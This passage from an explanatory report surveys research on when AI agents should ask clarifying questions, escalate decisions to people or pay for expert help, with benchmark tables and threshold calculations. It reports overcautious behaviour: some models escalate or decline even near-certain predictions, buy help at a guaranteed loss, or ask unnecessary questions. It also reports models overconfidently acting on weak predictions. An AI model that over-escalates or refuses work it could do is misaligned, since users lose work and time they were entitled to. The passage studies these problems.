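In the second test, the agent prepares breakfast for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) provides a text-based kitchen with eight tasks, such as making an omelet, and 16 simulated people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the agent satisfies. If it forgets to make the tea, it fails every preference about tea.

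Patel and colleagues also trained a "student" model to ask questions. A "teacher" model that knew the person's preferences showed what to do at each step, and the student learned to ask when a question would have made the teacher's action easier to predict. All the agents in the table use Llama-3.1-70B. "New people" are those whose preferences did not appear in training or in the examples given to REVOIR.

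| Agent | Familiar people | New people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Trained to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

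REVOIR with examples satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, about 13 to 15 percentage points more than the trained model, while asking about a fifth as many questions. The examples are full lists of other people's preferences, but for familiar people the prompt also includes the list of the person the agent is serving, among 11 others. The 56.0% for new people is therefore the fairer figure. The comparison of question counts also slightly favors REVOIR, because nothing pushed the trained model to ask fewer questions.

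It is less clear that the value calculation produced the gain. The scores in the table come from a version of REVOIR that tracks 16 separate preferences, each with its own probability. Another version, which tracks six complete lists of preferences, makes the same kind of calculation and asks a similar number of questions, but without examples it satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. So most of the gain without examples seems to come from representing the person's tastes better. The test also didn't include a version that used information gain.

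REVOIR may have stopped asking too soon. The researchers set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, so a question was worthwhile if it raised the expected score by a twentieth of a percentage point. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, although an agent that knew all the preferences scored 9.5 points higher than REVOIR did with new people. One possible reason is that REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Another is that the model's imagined plans and scores contained errors.

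The test also required REVOIR to ask all its questions before it acted in the kitchen, because its calculation can't yet handle questions between actions. At that point it has information about the rooms and furniture but hasn't seen any food. If it later finds soy milk and almond milk but no oat milk, it can't ask which the person would prefer. The other agents could ask at any time. Nobody could correct REVOIR afterwards either, so this test provides no evidence about the choice between questions and corrections.

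### What corrections involve in practice

People who work with coding agents already rely heavily on corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. If a question could have prevented every objection, acting first would be the better policy only when a correction is less than about 2.2 times as burdensome as a question (1/0.46). That limit is too strict, because many objections were reports of failures that no question would have prevented, such as code that didn't run.

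Experienced users seem to prefer stepping in later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This makes sense if most actions are easy to reverse. Anthropic used Claude to classify about a million actions by agents of all kinds, and it classified only 0.8% as irreversible. But it saw each action in isolation, and an action that is reversible in principle may still take a lot of work to undo.

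Acting first can also bring out preferences the user would not have thought to mention. In the user study from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often left out details such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent going against their preference. A question about brands would also have brought out the preference, but the agent would have had to know that the brand mattered.

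A correction usually takes more than the single sentence that REVOIR's simulated user writes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a cycle in which people check the result, look through the agent's past actions for the mistake, explain what to change and wait while the agent redoes the work from there. In three trials with the cooking game *Overcooked*, participants saw that something had gone wrong but didn't find the first error. They had expected the agent to fix it later. The effort a correction takes, k, therefore grows with the work the agent does before anyone looks at it, and an agent can keep k low by showing a draft early.

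The correction can also be wrong. REVOIR's imagined users always know what they want and describe it truthfully. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies household agents whose users may make false claims when correcting them, and its method checks these claims against the surroundings before acting. The agent can look in the cupboard if someone says the milk is there, but it can't check a claim about what the user meant in the same way.

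Finally, the agent has to be able to repair the mistake. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, restored 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models take over. A full recovery required undoing the error and finishing the task without doing other damage, and in some settings also telling the user what had happened. The best model managed this in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with guidance on how to make the repair. No available action could have fixed 15 of the errors.

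A user who says "that was wrong" gives the agent less than full guidance. In one of the three environments, telling models that they had made an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. Guidance on how to fix it raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 in 228 attempts at errors known to be fixable. The strongest result was in customer service tasks, where GPT-6.1-sol, given such guidance, fully recovered from 13 of 18 fixable errors (72%). Redrafting a poster is much easier than fixing those errors. But if the agent were choosing between two customers' accounts instead of the April and May concerts, with the rest of the example unchanged, 72% would fall short of the 82% needed to justify acting first.

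## Act or Escalate: do models hand over decisions at the right threshold?

In REVOIR, SAGE-Agent and the method of Dong and colleagues, a program works out whether to ask. Most agents in use have no such program, so the language model itself decides whether to carry on, using whatever threshold its training left it with. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this threshold in eight models and then tried to change it.

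### Supplying the belief from outside

The models predicted decisions that real people had made: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. Each model first made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the decision to a person.

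A model that often escalates may doubt its predictions, or it may trust them but demand near-certainty before it acts. To tell these apart, the researchers gave the model an outside estimate of accuracy. It came from a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features. For a loan, the prompt might report that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers could then plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They call the accuracy at which it escalates half the time its implicit threshold. A model with a low threshold proceeds readily, and one with a high threshold usually hands the decision over. (The paper's introduction gets this direction backwards, but its results section has it right.)

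The correct threshold is 1 − c/L, as in the slides example. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

This formula assumes that the person always decides correctly. That is reasonable when the question is which film the user prefers, but a hotel manager can't be sure whether a guest will cancel. Shaikh's rule for handing over to a fallible helper would lower the threshold from 75% to 65% for a manager who is right 90% of the time.

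### Thresholds from 53% to above 100%

All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, though not always smoothly. Their thresholds differed widely. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio, L/c = 1/(1 − threshold), at which each threshold would be correct.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
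| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

Nobody told the models how bad a mistake or an escalation would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would get an agent that acts as if mistakes were about five times as serious, relative to escalations. The thresholds of these two models differ by 38 percentage points, compared with 25 for the two Qwen models and over 30 for the two from Mistral. Size doesn't predict which model is more cautious. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

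A threshold can exceed 100% because the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the threshold to be the accuracy at which that line crossed 50%. Suppose a model escalates 90% of the time at 60% accuracy and 70% of the time at 90% accuracy. Its line reaches 50% at 120% accuracy. By the same line, the model would still escalate 63% of predictions that were certain to be right, which no cost ratio could justify.

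The calculation also doesn't separate caution from insensitivity. A model that responds only weakly to the accuracy figure has a nearly flat line, which may cross 50% far outside the possible range. Making Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B more responsive to the evidence might therefore matter more than lowering their thresholds.

The threshold also seems to depend on the subject. In a fifth set of tasks, six of the models predicted whom a person would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable accident. Qwen3.5-9B was right 61% of the time when it had the decision tree's figure. With a threshold of 56%, it should have escalated less than half of these cases, but it escalated 68%. It may have given mistakes more weight because lives were at stake, as the theory recommends when nobody states how bad a mistake would be. A company that measured an agent's threshold on hotel bookings would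 then have to measure it again for medical appointments.

### What the models assume about their own accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next removed the accuracy figure, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate by comparing how often the model escalated with and without the figure. Suppose a model escalates 60% of the time when the stated accuracy is 70%, and 40% of the time when it is 80%. If the model also escalates 40% of the time with no figure, its inferred estimate is 80%. This assumes that removing the figure doesn't change the model's threshold, but the model may be more cautious without the figure.

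The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%) between these estimates and actual accuracy. Each comparison covered one model and one type of case, such as applicants with high credit scores. Average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80% across the models, while their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%.

GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but individual estimates were often far off in both directions. They were as much as 38 points too low on some loans and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The model would therefore have interrupted people about loans it could handle and acted on comments it was likely to misjudge.

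Overconfidence and a low threshold make each other worse. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points and has a threshold of 56% will act on predictions that are right only 46% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Mixtral 8x7B combined the highest estimate of its own accuracy with a threshold above 100%, which would offset some of its overconfidence. The two problems need different fixes, because correcting only Mixtral's overconfidence would make it escalate even more.

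Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, separated belief from threshold in another way. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and estimated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of them, and was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The prompt included "It's better to be safe than sorry", so a different prompt might have given a different threshold.

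Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7% at the highest. About two thirds of the effect came through the model's confidence in its answers, and about a quarter through a change in how it acted at a given level of confidence. So at least in this model, confidence helps cause the decision, and the division into a belief and a threshold reflects how the model decides.

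### Stating the costs and allowing time to reason

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, and let them reason longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice that the resulting 75% threshold requires. Every prompt included the accuracy figure.

| Added to the prompt or settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
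| Costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without stated costs, the models couldn't know that the threshold should be 75%, so the first row is a baseline and not much of a test of their judgment. Qwen3.5-9B needed both reasoning and stated costs. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and stating the costs alone made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, which may be why stating the costs was enough to help it.

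The scores count every wrong choice equally, although some hardly matter. With a loss of 4 for a wrong action and 1 for an escalation, acting at 74% accuracy has an expected loss of 0.26 × 4 = 1.04, only slightly worse than escalating. At 55% accuracy, the expected loss is 1.8. A model that chooses correctly 79% of the time could therefore be close to the best possible result or well short of it, depending on which choices it gets wrong.

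There is also a simpler explanation for the improvement. Both models started with thresholds well below 75%, so any warning about mistakes that made them more cautious would have raised their scores, even if they had ignored the number four. Testing several cost ratios would have ruled this out, but these prompting tests used only one. (The next experiment, on paying for an expert's answer, varies the price.)

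Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that testing a single threshold can make the effect of a prompt's wording look like obedience to a rule. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to decline a question whenever their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share they declined by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen.

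The models in Moon's study did no better when the prompt told them the probability that their answer was correct. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. They had to pick one of two letters without working out the comparison first, so the result is consistent with Qwen3.5-9B's failure to use the stated costs until it could reason.

Larger models also have trouble with such instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models almost never declined more questions as the penalty for an error rose from 0.1 to 100 points, although applying the correct threshold to their own stated confidence would have raised their scores. GPT-4o can instead ask for help too often. Moon reports that when Kumaran and colleagues told it to seek a stronger model's advice if its confidence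 was below 10%, it did so on 47% of questions. Each question had four options, so the most probable one always had a probability of at least 25%, and a model that followed the instruction would never have asked.

### Training a model to do the calculation

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that follow the same steps. The model takes the accuracy from the prompt, subtracts it from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result is above 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 8, the result is 0.09 × 8 = 0.72, so the model should act. With a ratio of 20, it is 1.8, so the model should escalate.

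The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model then made the right choice in every test case but one, including every case about films, which it had not seen in training. In the one exception, acting and escalating had exactly the same expected cost. (The paper gives a score of 98.3% for that test and describes 300 cases, which would mean five errors. A single error fits a test of about 60.)

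The tests used the same six ratios as training. A model that has learned to multiply can probably handle a new ratio, such as 7, but the published results don't include one.

The researchers also tested the trained model on hotel bookings and loans without giving it the accuracy figure. Its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. It still went through the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The table shows what happens if the made-up figure is always 80%.

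| Cost ratio | Correct threshold | Calculated cost of acting | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.4 | Act |
| 4 | 75% | 0.8 | Act |
| 8 | 87.5% | 1.6 | Escalate |
| 10 | 90% | 2 | Escalate |
| 20 | 95% | 4 | Escalate |
| 50 | 98% | 10 | Escalate |

The choice now depends only on the cost ratio and is the same for every booking or loan. This is usually right at a ratio of 2 or 50, where almost any plausible accuracy leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, the right choice depends on whether a prediction is more than 75% accurate, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. If it had made errors only at that ratio, the average would have stayed above 90%, so the made-up figures must have caused errors at other ratios too.

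The model had therefore learned where to find the accuracy and how to use it, but not how to judge its own predictions. Its 84% score is little evidence of self-knowledge, because a program that looked only at the cost ratio could probably score about as well. Knowing how to use a given accuracy is still useful if something else supplies a reliable probability, such as a record of how often similar decisions turned out well. But an agent that has to work out which meeting a user meant usually has no decision tree to consult.

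Moon tried the harder task of training a model to follow a threshold when it has to judge its own chance of being right. OLMo 3 7B, trained on decisions at two thresholds, did not follow new thresholds consistently, and one extra line in the prompt stopped it from declining questions. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule it had learned from.

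### How often Claude Code asks in real use

Outside the lab, nobody gives the agent a cost ratio or an accuracy figure. The largest published record of how often an agent asks comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but by a smaller margin.

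This is the direction the theory predicts, because a complex task gives an agent more chances to misunderstand, and more work is lost if it does. But some stops involved no decision about whether asking was worthwhile. When Claude classified the reasons, 12% of stops were requests for missing passwords or other access, without which the agent may have been unable to continue. Another 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% were about vague or incomplete requests, and 11% asked for approval before an action.

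The rate also can't show whether Claude Code asks often enough. Suppose a question is worth asking in 2% of turns on simple tasks and 10% of turns on complex ones. An agent that asks in 2% of turns on simple tasks and 5% on complex ones more than doubles its rate but misses at least half of the worthwhile questions on complex tasks. If a question is worth asking in only 3% of turns on complex tasks, the same agent asks too often. Anthropic's finding is consistent with both cases. An agent with the right rate may still ask at the wrong moments, and Anthropic warns that Claude may do this or ask unnecessary questions. It adds that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts, may affect the figures.

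Judging whether a single question was worth asking requires knowing what the agent would have done without asking, how much harm that would have caused and how much the interruption bothered the user, but usage logs record only what happened. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, acknowledges that the company can't observe real-world outcomes or ask these users whether they got what they wanted.

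How often agents stop to ask is uncertain. Baumann and colleagues, whose volunteers shared their sessions publicly, note that Claude Code stopped to ask far less often in their data than in Anthropic's. The two studies may not count the same things as questions, and the volunteers were early users of a new tool. Coding agents in their data asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted new or changed code, and in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or a test. Sessions in which users threw away all of the agent's work usually never reached the dataset, so some of the worst failures to ask are probably missing.

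A developer could better test whether the threshold is right by overriding a random sample of an agent's decisions, making it proceed when it was about to ask and ask when it was about to proceed. Comparing the time users spend on questions and repairs with and without these overrides would show whether the threshold is too high or too low. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in a simulated environment. With real users, the overrides would cause some mistakes that a question would have prevented, so a developer could run the test only on work that is easy to undo. It would therefore provide little evidence about the threshold for actions such as deleting a database.

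## Paying for an expert's answer: do models respond to the price of help?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's prompting tests used a single cost ratio. A stricter test varies the price of help and checks whether the model's choices change with it. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues) ran such a test in November 2026.

They gave 2,291 multiple-choice questions to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Five were from the Qwen family, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. On each question, the model could pick one of four answers or pay for an expert's. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a charge for waiting (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 or 1.5 points). Every model saw every question under all 54 combinations.

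### When an expert's answer is worth buying

A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, whoever gives it. A model that asks pays the full price even if the expert is wrong. Let z be the probability that the model's own best answer is right, a the expert's accuracy and c the total price. Answering alone has an expected score of z. Asking has an expected score of

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(0 − c) = a − c

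so the model should ask when z < a − c. This is Shaikh's rule for a fallible helper, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and no work left to save. The table applies it to an 80% accurate expert who charges no fixed fee.

| Charge for waiting | Score if the expert is right | Expected score from asking | Ask if own confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 70% |
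| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | never |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.70 | never |

At a price of 0.8, asking is worse on average than guessing at random among four answers, because asking earns at most 0.2 points and a random guess earns an average of 0.25. Asking can still turn out better on a given question, since a wrong guess earns nothing. At a price of 1.5, asking is always worse, because it leaves the model with −0.5 at best, while answering alone earns at least 0.

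To calculate the right choice at lower prices, You and colleagues needed each model's confidence, so they asked the same questions without mentioning an expert and recorded the probability each model assigned to its best answer. After an adjustment based on 1,000 other questions, these probabilities differed from actual accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points on average. The result at a price of 1.5 points doesn't depend on these estimates, because asking at that price is the wrong choice regardless of what the model knows.

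### Help at a certain loss

All seven models still bought help for 1.5 points in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. A model that would be right 70% of the time on its own loses an average of 1.4 points each time it buys an 80% accurate expert's answer at that price.

The models also responded oddly to smaller penalties. When the penalty for waiting rose from 0 to 0.1 points, four of the models asked more often, by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Several models also asked more often when the prompt mentioned a wait that carried no penalty. Perhaps any extra text about the expert makes the model more likely to choose the expert, regardless of what the text is about. Experiments on the internal activity of three models loosely fit this explanation. When the researchers copied part of that activity between two versions of the same question, the balance between asking and answering shifted in the direction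 associated with the change in penalty or wording.

The expert's accuracy hardly affected how often the models asked for help. Raising it from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42.0 to 72.4 percentage points, depending on the model, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6. The models also treated equally good offers differently. A free expert who is right 60% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time for 0.2 points are both worth 0.60, so a model should make the same choice about each. Some decisions also changed depending on whether the prompt called the 0.2 a fee or a charge for waiting, which shouldn't matter either.

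You and colleagues then tested 46 models from nine developers, with an 80% accurate expert and no fixed fee. At a price of 1.5 points, the lower end of the confidence interval for the asking rate was above 5% in 28 models and above 50% in 16. The text names GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol among the recent models but doesn't give their individual rates. Since 18 of the 46 models didn't clearly buy help at a guaranteed loss, the totals don't show whether the newest ones do.

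The researchers also turned reasoning off for the seven models in the main test and read each decision from the first token of the reply. They had picked only models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when an 80% accurate expert was free. The percentages therefore describe snap decisions by fairly small models, and an agent that reasons before it acts might do better.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

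The models do seem to have a usable sense of their own confidence. In the main test, they asked for help more often when their confidence was lower. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that models adjust how often they decline questions when a prompt changes the confidence threshold. To decide whether to buy help, a model must also compare its confidence with the expert's accuracy minus the price.

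To test this step alone, You et al. removed the questions and left only the numbers. Suppose a model's own accuracy is 70%, the expert's is 90% and the price is 0.3. Asking the expert is worth 0.60 (0.90 minus 0.30) and answering alone is worth 0.70, so the model should answer alone. All seven models could read the numbers and tell which of two was larger, but they chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of these trials. Always asking or always answering would have scored 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores (here, 0.70 and 0.60), the models chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. So their errors came mostly from failing to work out what each option was worth.

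One obvious fix, putting the expert's expected score into the prompt for a real question, lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers to science questions by 5.6 to 35.6 points. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect. If a model is right 70% of the time and the expert is worth 0.60, it should answer alone. But if the added numbers reduce its accuracy to 50%, answering alone earns only 0.50, and asking becomes the better choice. In a single output, the models had to choose an answer and decide whether to ask, so information meant for the decision could interfere with the answer.

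Earlier evidence points to the same difficulty. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on hard science questions that the models could answer or refuse. In one version, a wrong answer lost a point and a right one earned nothing, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the question with a plain gamble on the same terms, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

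Splitting the work into separate prompts helped. The model first answered, then rated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still worse than the 0 it would have scored by refusing every question. A single prompt that listed the same three steps raised the score only to −3.43. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate prompts. But separate prompts lowered scores when the penalty for mistakes was small, because the models kept refusing questions on which even a random guess was worthwhile.

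### Training the model, or taking the decision away from it

You and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to choose between answering and asking. They measured regret, the expected score of the better option minus that of the model's choice. On new questions with similar prices, regret fell by 59% to 87%.

Some of this gain may come from a general shift toward asking less. Two control versions of Qwen3-4B could not learn how asking should change with the charge for waiting, because one was trained on a single charge and the other on terms that didn't match the choices it was learning. Both still reduced regret. At waiting charges of 0.4 to 0.7 points, higher than in most of the training, they reduced it by 0.217 and 0.187 points per question. The full training reduced it by 0.067 to 0.198 in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, and increased it in SmolLM3-3B. When the researchers moved the charge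 from asking to answering alone, which makes asking more attractive, the two controls did worse than before training. The full training did teach the models something about thresholds, because their choices came closer to following one.

Training also made the models less consistent between offers with the same expected value. This can happen even when their choices improve. Suppose a model's own answer is worth 0.70 and it sees three offers worth 0.60 each. If it always asks, it is perfectly consistent but has a regret of 0.10 each time. If training teaches it to turn down two of the three, its average regret falls to 0.03, but it now treats equal offers differently. The inconsistency still matters to a user, since rewording a price could change what the agent does.

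The other remedy leaves the model out of the decision. In the test, eight small models answered 2,000 trivia questions, and the expert was a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with a stated accuracy of 64%. Each small model rated its confidence from 0 to 9, and a program converted the ratings into calibrated probabilities. The program asked the expert whenever that probability was below 0.64 minus the price. With the same answers from the models and the expert, the program earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices would have. The models never saw the expected scores while answering, so their accuracy didn't suffer.

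The rule worked just as well when it used one accuracy figure per model instead of a confidence for each question, with gains of 0.185 to 0.276. Gemma-4-E4B effectively reported the same confidence, 51.6%, for every question, yet it had one of the largest gains, 0.271. For this model, the program bought help when the price was 0.1 points or less and refused it at 0.2 or more.

The gain therefore comes largely from refusing overpriced help, and its size depends on the prices in the test. In a third of the conditions, the charge applied to answering without help, so asking was the better choice on average. A model that is right 51.6% of the time and always asks would gain about 0.27 points from the rule, with more than four fifths of that coming from the two highest prices, 0.8 and 1.5 points. An agent that never faces such prices would gain much less from an outside rule.

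### Calibrate-Then-Act

A program can also supply the probabilities and leave the decision to the model. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tried this first on a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The model can pick a box immediately or check one first, which shrinks the prize. If the boxes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model should check the most likely box when a check leaves 90% of the prize, but pick that box immediately when a check leaves only half.

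The table shows how often Qwen3-8B followed the policy that the researchers treat as optimal.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities not given | 11% | 23% |
| Probabilities given | 20% | 94% |

(By the rule in the main text, a model should pick a box once its probability exceeds the share of the prize that a check leaves. This is exact for two boxes but recommends slightly too many checks for three.)

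The top row is a weak test, because a model can't be expected to follow a policy that depends on probabilities it doesn't have. In the bottom row, where the prompt included the probabilities, reasoning raised the match from 20% to 94%. This suggests that the models in the paid-expert test might have handled prices better if they had been allowed to reason, at least if they had also been told their own accuracy.

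On real questions the improvement was small. Ding and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 factual questions and let it search a text collection before answering. Searching multiplied its reward by a stated fraction between 0.10 and 0.65. The model's confidence ratings were badly calibrated, with an average error of 0.618, which a correction learned from other questions reduced to 0.029. With the corrected confidence rating in the prompt, the average reward was 0.293, compared with 0.283 for reasoning alone.

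A single accuracy figure would not have been enough here. The model was right 22.6% of the time without searching and 57.8% with it, so a rule based on these averages would search whenever the fraction was above 0.39. By my calculation, that rule would earn about 0.26, less than the reasoning model earned unaided. Information about individual questions matters more when some are easy for the model and others are hopeless, and when prices are close enough to the threshold for those differences to change the decision.

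The last task was to write code that reads a data file whose format is hidden. The model could run a small test of the format before trying its code, and a separate predictor estimated the format from the file's name. Reinforcement learning without these estimates taught the model to test first every time, however small the penalty for a failed attempt. When trained with the estimates, the model sometimes ran its code first, more often when the penalty was small, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

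### From a paid expert to a user

Users usually know what they meant, so a model that ignores the accuracy of its source would make fewer mistakes with clarifying questions. It could still go wrong with permission prompts, which people often approve without reading. Users also don't tell a model how many points it will lose by asking. In the trivia test, some prompts described the wait as the state of a server, and each second deducted 0.01 points. Phi-4-mini appropriately asked for help less often when the delay rose from zero to 20 seconds, on 29.7% of questions instead of 68.6%. But it asked on 70.8% at 150 seconds, when asking guaranteed a loss.

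Some models also handle prices poorly when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models ambiguous factual questions, such as how many basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The model could answer, cover several readings or ask a simulated user which they meant. A fully correct answer earned 100 points, and the prompt stated the price of a clarifying question. The table shows how often each model asked.

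| Price of a question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 2 9B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.6% | 33.9% | 54.8% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| 20 | 49.6% | 22.4% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when questions were expensive as when they were free. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the price rose, but it adjusted much less than the small model that Berant and colleagues had trained on conversations with different prices. The trained model also responded sensibly to prices it hadn't seen in training. It was less reliable on individual questions. When a rise in price from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the model switched correctly 45% of the time.

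An outside rule is harder to apply to users, because the program has to estimate what a question is worth. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of limiting questions in customer service and shopping tasks, where simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Its measure of attention cost adds 1 point for each question, up to 1 more if the question is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it is unnecessary. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. The table gives averages over eight models, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

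| Method | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Prompt to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| Program that compares information gain with a threshold | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Enforced limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| The same limit, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The program in the third row adapts the method of Dong and colleagues, but it scores questions by information gain about the user's needs. It lowered the reward without saving the user any effort. The program in the trivia test had a much easier task because it received the price and the expert's accuracy as exact numbers.

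The enforced limit is cruder because it ignores what each question is worth, but it saved about 3.4 points of attention cost for each point of reward lost, compared with 1.9 for the prompt to ask sparingly. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much a user minds questions. The review, in which the model checks each proposed question against the user's earlier answers, saved a little more.

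The paid-expert results also don't imply that agents ask users too many questions. Those experiments listed "consult the expert" as an option beside every question, while a coding agent has to ask without such a prompt, and Claude Code does so in only a few percent of turns. Newer models may also choose their questions better. In the customer service tests, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention cost as any of the other six models.

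## Ask2Decide: do agents ask about the facts that change the plan?

The expert in the last experiments always answered the question, so a model only had to decide whether to pay for an answer. An agent that plans someone's work also has to work out which facts it hasn't been told. A dispatcher who asks for today's delivery routes may not think to mention that one driver has to be back by 10:00. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The paper came out in November as ongoing work, so the numbers may change.

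The agent receives a short request and a set of records, such as addresses and vehicle capacities. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has a list of facts that the records don't show, such as a closed road or a truck that broke down this morning. The agent can question the operator, run an optimization solver and submit a plan. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", and not general ones like "Any other constraints?" If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, but the agent knows that the main score is for the first plan.

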